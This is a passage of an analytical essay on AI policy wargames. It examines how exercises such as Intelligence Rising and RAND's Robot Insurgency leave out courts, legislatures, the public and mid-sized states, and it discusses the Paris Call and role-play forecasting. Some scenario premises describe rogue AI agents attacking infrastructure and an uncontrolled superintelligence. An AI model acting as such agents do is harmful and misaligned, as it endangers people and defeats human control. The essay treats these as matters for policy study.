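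Bradford and colleagues also say that domestic law, including constitutions, limits what governments can do in this contest. How much a supplier can resist therefore depends partly on where it is based. An American cloud company can sue its government, but Huawei is much less able to defy the Chinese government.

Even an obedient supplier has choices that affect the outcome. The January policy allowed Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell H200s in China, but did not oblige it to. Nvidia could decide that the conditions were too burdensome, or it could apply and argue that every refused sale helps Huawei. A player could make that argument to the president's team, and a Huawei player could make it more or less convincing by revealing how many chips the company can deliver. In a game about a crisis lasting a few days, the facilitator can probably leave this out and assume that chip makers obey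 a clear order. That assumption is much harder to defend in games that cover several years, like Intelligence Rising, because suppliers have time to lobby, find new customers and build factories elsewhere.

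## What is missed without courts, legislatures and the public?

In Long Pause, the president's team ordered a six-month halt to large training runs, and the facilitator ruled that the chip makers obeyed. The order stood because nobody played a judge, a legislator or a voter. A chip maker that objected could have asked a federal judge to suspend the order, lobbied Congress to withhold the money for enforcing it, or waited for voters to tire of the halt.

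### What each can do to a president's plan

A court can suspend a plan while it decides whether the plan is legal. In the United States, the fastest way is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours and which normally lasts up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction takes longer because both sides argue first, but it can last until the case ends. A judge can also suspend only part of a plan. In Long Pause, a judge might have suspended the halt for the other companies but kept it for the one whose model broke into the power network.

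Congress can refuse a president money or legal powers, often by not voting, and it can also vote a proposal down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although senior Trump administration officials had supported the ban.

Presidents can sometimes act without a new vote by using money that Congress has already approved. In August 2025, for example, the administration took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel in return for grants meant to support American chip production. In the Two Moonshots scenario of Predd and colleagues, an AI company asks the government for direct support. Someone playing a congressional leader could have told the security advisers whether they could use money already approved or needed a vote.

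State regulators can act without waiting for the federal government. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within two days the company had stopped driverless rides nationwide. The committee in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down dangerous vehicles and robots but thought the federal government was poorly equipped to do it. A state official could have pointed out that California regulators had some of the authority the committee was looking for.

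The public has the least formal power. People can vote a president out. They can also destroy machines the government wants to keep running, or ignore an instruction to disconnect their devices.

| Actor | What it can do to the plan | In Intelligence Rising | In Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Suspend all or part of it | A check based on influence scores | No seat |
| Congress | Refuse money or legal powers | A check on internal stability | No seat |
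| State regulators | Withdraw permits or set their own rules | No seat | No seat |
| The public | Vote, ignore or resist | Dice rolls for elections, and a stability score | Victims in the briefing; players discussed its reaction in two of four runs |

### Nationalisation in Intelligence Rising

Congress and the courts appear in Intelligence Rising mainly when the American team tries to nationalise an AI company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe two extra checks that the facilitator might require. One represents opposition in Congress and tests the government's internal stability. The other represents a legal challenge by the company and sets the government's "soft power", a score for influence, against the company's. Facilitators varied somewhat in how they handled nationalisation.

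Under the second check, the company with more influence has a better chance in court. Influence does help in real life, if only because influential companies can afford good lawyers, but a court also has to decide whether the president has the legal authority to take over a company. That was the central question in the best-known American case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the companies went to court within hours. One judge refused to intervene immediately. Another ruled against the seizure three weeks later, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day. The Supreme Court ended the seizure on 2 June, after 55 days.

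Six of the nine justices found that Truman had acted without authority from Congress. Truman had invited Congress to step in, but it had not passed a law either way. Congress's inaction therefore affected the Court's ruling, and a game that treats the two institutions as separate checks can miss this connection. If the American team spends a turn persuading Congress to pass a nationalisation law, the company's lawsuit should become much weaker, but the company's influence score stays the same unless the facilitator adjusts it.

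The checks also affect the game's apparent lessons about China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often gives China an advantage. They also consider nationalisation the most effective way to coordinate AI companies, especially when international agreements support it. The designers were right to make nationalisation harder for the American team, because a Chinese court would be very unlikely to return a company to its owners. But the size of China's advantage depends on how hard the facilitators made it to overcome the American checks, so the game cannot provide independent evidence of that size.

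The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, lets the US government direct industry for national defence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as effectively allowing federal agencies to nationalise companies or take over their operations. American teams very rarely used it, and the facilitators suggest that companies were protected by the influence and economic power they had gained by late in the game. A lawyer might have offered a simpler reason, which is that the act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The remaining powers mainly let the government put its own orders first, allocate materials and finance production. A president could still try to use the act to take over an AI laboratory, but the company would have a serious legal case against it.

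The public has no seat in the game but affects it through elections and a score for global stability. Every second turn, a dice roll decides the US election, and the facilitator takes into account factors such as unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and the economy. Teams playing the US government therefore had to consider voters, and sometimes used their actions only to improve the election chances of the president or a successor from the same party.

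Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that populations, like governments, are slow to adapt to AI. AI became the deciding issue in a presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end. But nobody played the voters, so this finding mostly reflects what the facilitators thought voters would care about. The facilitators may be right, since inflation and wages usually matter more to voters than technology. Still, a player representing workers who had lost their jobs to AI would have had a strong reason to make it an issue earlier.

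The stability score is even less specific. It starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, because of neglected AI problems or hostile acts between the United States and China. Mass unemployment and a naval blockade can therefore both lower it, although a president would respond to them very differently. So would the public, which might rally behind the government during a blockade but turn against it over lost jobs.

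### How quickly courts have acted

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026 shows how much a court can change within one turn of a wargame. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against both measures. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

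The injunction came 27 days after the president's announcement. A turn in Intelligence Rising lasts two years, so the order, the lawsuit and both rulings would fit into its first two months. A turn in the AI Futures Project's exercise lasts one to three months, so the injunction would come during the first turn or just after it. In Robot Insurgency, the committee meets for the second time after a week, and a week after the announcement Anthropic had not yet sued.

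The government lost in one court and kept part of what it wanted in another, so a company in Anthropic's position could still work with some agencies but not all. A check that the president's team either passes or fails can't produce that split result, and it would also leave out the bargaining that follows, when both sides know they could still lose.

Courts can restrict AI companies without the president's involvement. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order came in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, who wanted the conversations as possible evidence. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost, and it had to keep new conversations until 26 September. The case changed how OpenAI handled the data of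 a very large number of people, but few wargame designers would have thought to include a newspaper in a scenario about AI.

A court can move much faster when it has to than it did in the Anthropic case, which weakens one objection designers can raise, that none of this helps in a crisis lasting days. They can argue that if AI agents are taking over factories, the committee will have made its decisions long before a judge has read the papers, as would have been true in the Anthropic case.

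In the early hours of 15 March 2025, five Venezuelans sued to stop the Trump administration from deporting them under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. Judge James Boasberg blocked their removal the same day, and by evening he had extended the order to everyone in custody whom the president's proclamation covered. Judging by speed alone, a court could have intervened in Robot Insurgency seven days before the committee's second meeting.

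The case also shows that a fast order may achieve little. Planes that had already left continued to El Salvador, despite the judge's spoken instruction to bring the passengers back. In April the Supreme Court lifted the order because the detainees had sued in the wrong place, but ruled that the government must give people notice and a chance to challenge their removal. An exercise that includes a judge therefore has to let the president's team decide whether to comply, and how quickly.

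In Robot Insurgency, a judge would probably defer to the government in the first week, since few judges would order officials to switch the machines back on after a cyberattack had killed 26 people. A judge would be more likely to grant a narrow exception, perhaps for a hospital that depends on its robots. Courts would matter more if the shutdown lasted for months or the committee chose an irreversible measure. Some players considered using electromagnetic pulse weapons against the rogue agents. These could permanently destroy innocent people's equipment, and a court that ruled a day late could not undo the damage.

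So the objection justifies leaving a judge out of a short crisis more often than it justifies leaving out the law. A government lawyer can tell a committee within minutes which orders a court is likely to suspend, and the committee may change its plan in response. Smith and colleagues list War, State, the Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence agencies as the sources of serving officials for the Robot Insurgency runs. They do not list the Justice Department, whose lawyers would have to defend a shutdown in court. An attorney general would fit the existing format without lengthening the session.

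### Public response and civil rights in Robot Insurgency

Players in two of the four Robot Insurgency runs chose to discuss how the public might respond. In the first turn, they wanted to keep panic from interfering with their plans. In the second, they knew that AI agents were responsible and started to ask what people might do to protect themselves.

Participants disagreed about what the government should encourage civilians to do. Some thought the threat was serious enough to call for a kind of civil defence, in which people might even destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others warned that vigilantes would wreck systems the government needed to end the crisis, and could make the situation worse. Smith and colleagues report that neither group settled on a role for civilians, but both agreed that the government would need effective messages whatever it decided.

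A committee of officials could reasonably want a communications plan, but such a plan treats people mainly as an audience. By the second meeting, residents of Los Angeles would have had a week to decide what to do about the robots in their streets and workplaces, with or without advice from Washington. If many had already disabled them, the debate about whether to encourage this would have come too late. The runs cannot show how likely that is, because the public could act only if the script or the facilitator had it do so.

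One player would struggle to represent the public, because people would react differently. A delivery company's customers might be willing to do without its robots for a month, while a person with a robotic wheelchair might refuse to switch it off for an hour. Two or three players with different interests could at least disagree with one another.

Players in two runs also raised civil rights when they looked back at what could have prevented the crisis. One idea was to build shutdown switches into robots, vehicles and other connected products, which made players worry about both security and civil rights. Anyone who controls such a switch, or steals access to it, can stop a stranger's car.

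The count of two runs is weak evidence of how much officials care about civil rights, because only some groups looked back. It does suggest that the subject came up most readily when players were designing a permanent system rather than responding to an attack. That would be a problem in a real emergency, when a government might adopt temporary powers that later become permanent. A civil liberties lawyer in the room would probably have raised the issue in the first turn, before the committee recommended a shutdown.

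Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reports that leading AI laboratories are running war games that appear to prepare them for a political revolt against their products. A company preparing for a revolt mostly needs to know how it would survive. It may pay less attention to what the protesters want and whether they have a point, particularly if its own staff play the protesters.

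### When business and civil society have the roles

RAND's Business and Civil Society games centred on people from outside the security world. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines their results with those of a second scenario, Economic Crisis. The 26 games took place between April 2025 and May 2026, with participants from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could very quickly put entire categories of workers out of a job, and the main fear was that existing safety nets would not cope. The games also dealt with the possible loss of what Sytsma calls social legitimacy, roughly people's acceptance of the institutions that govern them.

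Security officials in the other scenarios had different priorities. In Robot Insurgency, they most wanted to know who was behind the attack. In the Viral Uplift exercises of Shenk and colleagues, where an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, their priorities included monitoring, biosurveillance and better intelligence. Nobody in either series seems to have made unemployment a main concern, although a nationwide shutdown of robots or a pandemic would put many people out of work.

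The choice of players could explain the difference, but so could the scenarios. People briefed on a collapsing labour market will talk about jobs, whatever they do for a living. The 26 games also included government participants, so they don't cleanly compare officials with everyone else. RAND could separate the two explanations by having each group play the other's scenario. If union leaders and employers played Robot Insurgency and still spent much of their time on jobs, the players would probably account for a good part of the difference.

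A related RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), gives a better idea of what these actors could do in a crisis. It starts from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of very powerful AI in time. The study draws on five RAND tabletop exercises, published research, and interviews with people in business and civil society, so it is hard to tell which of its proposals came from players. Some of the proposals are still directly relevant to what the security officials were looking for.

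The Robot Insurgency committee wanted a way to shut down selected machines. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that even small companies using AI keep an inventory of where they use it and have procedures that let a person override it in important applications. A factory with such a procedure could stop its own robots without an order from the president. It would also know which robots it could do without, and the committee had no way to find that out in an afternoon.

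The committee also wanted messages that would keep the public calm. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that employers, unions, professional bodies and community organisations could provide credible information about AI and help people through a shock. In a crisis, a nurses' association might persuade nurses more easily than a national security adviser. It might also contradict the government if it thought the shutdown was endangering patients, and an exercise with only government players would miss that.

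Insurers and investors have less obvious powers. Cibralic and colleagues propose that insurers, investors and large customers make safety a condition of doing business. An insurer that refuses to cover a company's robots could take them out of use faster than Congress could pass a law. Including an insurer in an exercise would also be a useful test for an official who plans to rely on voluntary cooperation, because the insurer may care more about its own losses than about the government's priorities.

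These exercises add business and civil society, but neither has the powers of a court or a legislature. A union can call a strike and a company can refuse to cooperate, but they cannot declare the president's order unlawful. Exercises that give players those powers are easier to find outside AI.

### The Brennan Center's five exercises

In May and June 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, hosted five exercises about an authoritarian candidate winning the US presidency. According to the center's description, quoted in the forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, 175 people took part. Some played cabinet secretaries, agency heads, law enforcement officers and the military chain of command. Others represented Congress, the judiciary, state and local governments, the news media and parts of civil society.

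Many participants had relevant experience. They included former governors, state attorneys general and members of both chambers of Congress, as well as labour leaders, faith leaders, retired generals and business executives. The judiciary had a role, but the center does not name judges among the groups that took part, so lawyers or other participants may have played the judges. A former state attorney general would know how to bring a case against the government, but not necessarily how a judge would decide it.

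The exercises had a broad cast because the organisers wanted to find out whether institutions could resist abuses of power, which they could hardly do if a facilitator decided how every institution responded. According to The New Republic's *I Helped Run "War Games" on Trump's Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, they also wanted to find strategies for countering autocratic threats. This gave them a reason to look for ways to block the president, just as a security ministry has a reason to look for ways to make a plan work.

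The organisers found the results sobering, though they could easily have designed a game in which courts and Congress reliably stopped the president. One co-leader's account in The Bulwark describes an imagined America whose institutions look unchanged from outside while the norms inside them crumble. A dice roll for Congress would struggle to capture that, because the president's team would learn whether Congress resisted but not whether its members were afraid, divided or waiting for someone else to act first.

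An AI exercise could borrow from this design with fewer than 35 people. Two of the five sessions took place on Zoom, so participants can be in different cities, and organisers could invite a former judge or legislator for only the turn when the president's order takes effect. RAND also has some experience with mixing levels of government through WEST ROOK, a wargame described in its *Preparing the Homeland for Great-Power Conflict* (2026), which tested how Californian state and local officials and their federal partners set priorities during a large emergency. A version of Robot Insurgency with the same kinds of players could show what happens when the federal government wants to shut down a city's water system to protect it and the city refuses.

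## What is missed when mid-sized states have no seat?

In Long Pause, the president's team ordered a halt to all large training runs without asking where they were. If the American company had been training a model in Norway, the Norwegian government could have switched off the data centre that evening, or told the operator that American orders do not apply in Norway and left the president to put pressure on the company at home. Norway is a mid-sized state, meaning a country other than the United States and China with real but limited means to influence AI. Diplomats usually call such countries middle powers.

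### What a mid-sized state can do

A government that hosts data centres controls their permits and can cut off their electricity. The US government evidently cares which countries host them, since its November 2026 licensing rule restricts chip exports to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. In a game with only two powers, a data centre in Malaysia just adds to one power's compute score, and no player represents the Malaysian government.

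States with large markets can set conditions on the AI sold there. During Long Pause, the European Union could have announced that it would bar from its market any model trained in breach of the halt. That would worry a company with European customers, but not a laboratory building a model for its own country's army.

A few states control a step in the chip supply chain, as the Netherlands does through the toolmaker ASML. Their governments can restrict exports, but doing so means losing sales and may provoke retaliation.

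Intelligence is harder to see in a game, because it usually reaches the players as an inject. In Long Pause, a news report revealed that a Chinese laboratory was preparing a large training run. If an allied intelligence service had found this out instead, it could have told the president immediately, waited to check the information, or asked for a place at the talks with China in exchange for it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the committee most wanted to know who was behind the attack, and a foreign service might have known.

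Mid-sized states can also host negotiations, propose a text or refuse to sign one. Refusal matters most when an agreement needs nearly every country to sign. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would eventually need many countries besides the United States and China to join, and each could hold out for better terms.

### Absent, merged into "allies" or given a seat

Mid-sized states have no team in Intelligence Rising, which Avin and colleagues designed partly to study relations between the two leading AI powers.

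In other exercises, mid-sized states appear only as allies of a great power. RAND asks its players to assume that alliances look much as they do today, and the rules of the CNAS game about Taiwan gave joint actions a better chance of success. Such a rule is quick to apply, but it leaves out how hard it can be to get several governments to agree. Suppose a halt needs the cooperation of five countries with large data centres, and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is about 33 per cent. A facilitator who rolls once for "the allies" at 80 per cent more than doubles the president's chances. Real governments watch one another, so the true figure may well be higher than 33 per cent, but a single roll can't show which government has to move first.

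A few games have included a seat for Europe. In the early free-form game in Cambridge, one of the three players was president of the European Union. By 2035, somebody had built AGI, insiders' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent, and China was preparing a small city on Mars. A description of the final state can't show what the European president contributed to it. The role also made Europe more unified than it is, since no single person can commit all the EU's member states the way a US president can commit the federal government.

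Europe also had a player in the AI Futures game Optimal China, but a participant's account includes no European action that changed the result. This is only weak evidence that Europe was powerless, because the account is short and the European player was supposed to act as people expect the real Europe to, which leaves little room for surprise.

Missile strikes in the game could have given Europe bargaining power. They destroyed many of the world's data centres, so a month of Taiwan's chip production became a larger share of the remaining computing power, and Taiwan became more important. Each surviving data centre also became a larger share of the total. If Europe had 5 per cent of the world's computing power and strikes elsewhere destroyed 60 per cent of the total, Europe would hold an eighth of what was left. A European player who noticed this could have offered computing power to whichever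 side accepted a pause.

A variant of the game in which Europe is played as worried and competent would better test what a European seat can change. The cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France have the opposite gap, because they put a European government at the centre but had nobody to play the US or Chinese government.

### The Canadian workshop

Canada has published a fuller record of how AI looks from a mid-sized state. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that about 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Participants received a background paper in advance and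 discussed the scenarios in groups. The published account describes no roles or turns, so the format was looser than in most tabletop exercises.

The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties about 2030: how capable AI has become, whether people can reliably control it, and how many actors are at the frontier. These have five, two and three possible values, which gives 30 combinations. They chose five of these, favouring extreme ones that governments tend to neglect. In the table, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at most or all mental tasks.

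| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Some of the risks that participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026, but in use everywhere | Foreign interference through private AI companies; companies that undermine national laws |
| Precarious Precipice | Near human level, perhaps one breakthrough from AGI | Middle powers caught between rival blocs; loss of human expertise |
| Hypercompetition | Several controllable superintelligences, held by companies or by two states | Cyberwar; leading states annexing territory |
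| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Nuclear strikes to stop the leader; loss of sovereignty |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction; harm from extreme countermeasures |

The Hyperpower discussions differed sharply depending on who was in control. When China had the only superintelligence, some participants called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and no one identified any benefits. Several described the United States as Canada's ally and thought shared values would reduce the danger if a Western democracy developed superintelligence first. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some said the pragmatic course was "to hope to be on their good side".

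Participants were less trusting when they discussed an American superintelligence. They worried about a military coup, a fight over nationalisation, and an owner who kept the most advanced uses private. Their recommendations included diplomatic and economic sanctions on whoever controlled the system. It is difficult to see how Canada could sanction the United States while hoping for its goodwill. In a wargame, the participants would have had to choose between the two, and an American player could then have responded.

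The Canadian view also adds a question that the RAND exercises leave out, which is how an ally would live with American dominance. American security advisers have to decide what to do about China, but they have no reason to ask this question, while for Canadian officials it is an obvious one. The workshop shows that the officials had no settled answer in March 2025, although 30 people at one event can't speak for the Canadian government.

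The workshop is less informative about what Canada could do. Nobody had to decide whether to cut power to an American data centre or withhold intelligence from Washington. Many of the recommendations, such as improving incident reporting and stockpiling resources, would suit almost any country. The one most specific to mid-sized states is in the summary by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who think avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation between all governments with authority over the most advanced AI companies. If the leading powers are unwilling, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay the groundwork for agreements that those powers could join later.

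### How much leverage do these states have?

That recommendation assumes that preparatory work by weaker states can influence stronger ones, and some evidence supports this. Allied governments and industry protested the AI Diffusion Rule before the United States decided not to enforce it in 2025. In the CNAS game, the Taiwanese team refused to go along with American plans to move Taiwan's engineers. In both cases, allies resisted something Washington wanted, which is easier than persuading Washington to do something new.

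Gruetzemacher and colleagues are more sceptical, partly because weaker teams rarely affected their early games. Similarly, in the AI Futures game that resembled Plan A, Brazil was afraid to back China against the United States. In both cases, though, the result probably depended on the facilitator's view of the weaker states.

Real alliances also offer some support for the sceptics. The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* reports that 35 countries endorsed a joint statement on AI as the Trump administration built a coalition around AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security. Joining an American-led group may be a sign of weakness, or it may be a bargain in which a country gets better access to technology in return for its minerals, factories or political support. We can't tell which from a membership count, but a player briefed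 on what the country wanted could.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenarios assume that anyone who controls a superintelligence has effectively unlimited power over everyone who does not. If so, a mid-sized state has leverage only until someone else controls one. Optimal China began about nine months before superintelligence, long enough to shut a data centre but probably too short for a new market regulation to take effect. The same country would look much stronger in a game that started five years earlier.

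A mid-sized state could also try to become less dependent on the leaders. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private venture for "sovereign AI research" on 2 December. One of CIGI's scenarios already includes something similar. By 2030, government projects in Europe and the Middle East are making progress, but only the United States and China have superintelligence. A European project that trails them may be worth very little there, but it could still be useful before then if it gives European governments their own experts and a fallback model.

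### The Paris Call as a test

In autumn 2026, mid-sized states twice tried to influence how companies and great powers handle advanced AI. The first attempt came in September from Norway and Finland. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither the United States nor China was on the Finnish list.

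On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies as signatories and says that others can still join. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published a day later, lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

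| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Did not sign | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and others signed |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop models under their control |
| Serious incidents | Governments develop shared reporting | Signatories strengthen existing reporting and explore a cooperation mechanism |
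| International body | UN members explore a new institution that can enable verification | No new institution; signatories build on existing frameworks and networks |

A game with only American and Chinese governments could not produce an agreement like the Paris Call, because nobody would be there to propose it. In the Paris Call, three large American companies made commitments to foreign governments although their own government had not signed. The promised shutdown mechanisms also cover training and internal use, which rules about selling AI in Europe might not reach.

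The sceptics can point to gaps in the declaration, which sets no shared risk limits and, according to the French group CeSIA, lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The September call included mandatory testing, whereas the declaration supports evaluation consistent with companies' existing practices, so a company that already works with outside testers may not have to change anything. Signatories also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft the most important national authority is the US government, which did not sign.

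The states may have given up mandatory testing to get the companies to sign, but the two texts alone can't prove it because different governments were involved. Someone playing France in an exercise would face this choice between a stronger text and a longer list of signatories. An American official who listens to the talks and then declines to sign would make the choice harder.

The Paris Call tests only one kind of leverage, the ability to bring others together. Its signatories did not threaten to close their markets, switch off data centres or hold back intelligence, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if they did. Even the companies' compliance will be hard to interpret. If OpenAI and Anthropic share more test results than Google and Meta over the next year, the Paris Call might be the reason, or the companies that signed may already have been willing to share.

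A single seat for Europe would also hide differences among EU members that appear in the lists of signatories. Eight of the EU's 27 members were on the Finnish list in September, including Germany and Spain but not France. Three were on the Dutch list in November, including France but not Germany or Spain. Only Finland and the Netherlands were on both. The wording also varied slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. Two European players, perhaps one for France and one for Germany, would at least have to agree on a text before presenting it to Washington.

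### Countries without a seat in the sample

Apart from China, no country outside Europe and North America has a confirmed seat in any of the eleven exercises. Taiwan had its own team in the CNAS game, which was about chips and is not one of the eleven. Brazil came up in an AI Futures game, but the facilitator probably spoke for it. India, Japan and South Korea have no known role, nor do Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, the four Asian countries named in the American licensing rule. The United Arab Emirates, Australia, Kenya and South Africa, which joined the September call, also have no known role. Some of the early free-form games included governments that Avin and colleagues do not name, so a few of these countries may have had a player.

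These countries have different means of influence. South Korea has memory-chip makers that AI companies depend on, while Malaysia has data centres that Chinese companies may want to rent. Kenya probably has less control over chips or computing power, and Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call, may have too little influence to count as a mid-sized state. Their support can still matter to a government that wants a global agreement. The September call asks for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and warns against widening the gap in who benefits from AI. In an exercise about a worldwide pause, a Kenyan player could make such access a condition of support. American and Chinese players would then have to decide how much to concede for the pause, and whether to offer the same terms to other countries.

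## Can outsiders or language models stand in for a missing actor?

An organiser who wants Kenya or a chip maker represented in an exercise has to find someone to play the role. Kenyan diplomats and chip executives are rarely free to attend, so the role may go to whoever is available or to a language model. The role list then looks complete, although there may be nobody in the room who knows how the actor behaves.

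### Who played Intelligence Rising and Robot Insurgency

Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, 7 in the United States, 6 across Belgium, Sweden and France, 1 in Singapore and 8 entirely online. None of the in-person games was in China, although every game had a team playing the Chinese government. Players tended to be young, well-educated, affluent people from Europe and North America. Most came in groups whose members already knew each other, such as university classes, think tanks and the staff of AI companies. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

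In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, which the facilitators admit could reflect players' personal bias. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement work on AI risk.

Most players were more comfortable playing Western actors than playing the Chinese government or a Chinese company, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it isn't clear that the more confident portrayals were more accurate. Even American players struggled when an election in the game required them to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

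The games mostly show how Western players imagine China, although the real China may behave the same way. The facilitators report that Chinese teams took AI safety at least as seriously as American ones and were usually more consistent. The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most turns at the same table, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams. The facilitators also say that running the games has made them more accepting of China winning an AI race, provided that Western states keep their autonomy. A player who had worked at Tencent might have made China less predictable, for example by having the company sometimes resist Beijing.

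RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. According to Smith and colleagues, one run had 11 officials and no analysts, while the other three had only 6 officials among 39 players. In two of the four groups, current or former senior officials played committee roles they knew from experience.

A finding from all four runs is therefore more convincing than a finding from only two. Every group wanted to know who was behind the attack, so this concern does not depend on whether the players had worked in government. The public's reaction came up in only two runs, and Smith and colleagues do not say which two. If both groups were mostly analysts, a real committee might not discuss the public at all.

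### Students who predicted real conflicts

Some experiments suggest that outsiders can play a role surprisingly well. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined results for eight real conflicts, including a takeover battle between American phone companies, a nurses' pay dispute, and a 1975 quarrel in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates.

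Green disguised the names and gave participants a description of the conflict and a list of possible decisions. Some students read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Others played the parties and negotiated, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, also made forecasts.

Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. The students using only their own judgement were right in 31 per cent of their forecasts, as were the game theorists. The role-players were right in 62 per cent. They did best in all eight conflicts, but their accuracy ranged from 29 per cent for a protest by Dutch artists to 90 per cent for Iraq and Syria.

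Role-players might have done better only because they thought about the other side's point of view. *Role Thinking*, whose results Avin and colleagues cite in support of role-play, tested this by asking people to imagine how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation. Naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time, and second-year university students 33 per cent. When groups of novices interacted in role, their decisions were right 60 per cent of the time.

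Commentaries on Green's earlier results by Goodwin and by Erev and colleagues suggested that game theory might suit some types of conflict better than others. Green responded by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists' accuracy improved to 39 per cent on these, but the role-players reached 63 per cent. The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only seven or eight game-theory forecasts per new conflict.

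The experiments compared outsiders who role-played the conflict with people who only thought about it. They did not compare the student role-players with real nurses or Syrian officials, who might have done better still. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends the method but advises that role-players be somewhat similar to the people they represent.

Insiders also helped to write some of the material. For a pay dispute at a students' association in New Zealand, Green interviewed the three main people involved, who commented on drafts and suggested decisions that the parties might have reached, so the students started with a realistic list of options. A designer could do the same for Long Pause. In an hour's interview, a chip company's sales manager might explain that the firm has already sold this year's output. A defence analyst whose brief included that fact could play the firm fairly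 well.

So a role can count as represented without an insider if the brief contains the important facts, but not if the finding depends on something only the actor would know. The experiments also took the list of parties as given, so they can't show how much accuracy an exercise loses when a party is missing.

Even good role-playing produced wrong forecasts more than a third of the time. When Green combined the forecasts for each conflict, the result was right for seven of the eight. Organisers who run an AI exercise only once cannot combine results to correct for an unusual group.

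### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had a language model, ChatGPT 4.0, play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO has to decide whether the move is commercial or military.

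In their written instructions to the model, the organisers assigned numerical weights to several Russian institutions, giving the most to Putin's government. They also penalised escalation according to the average risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model produced one national decision with a package of actions. A gamemaster checked its decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

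When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, stopped Arctic oil exports and released staged footage that showed Norway as the aggressor. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. Organisers could have scripted an inject with a similar effect, but only by guessing in advance that Norway would try to board.

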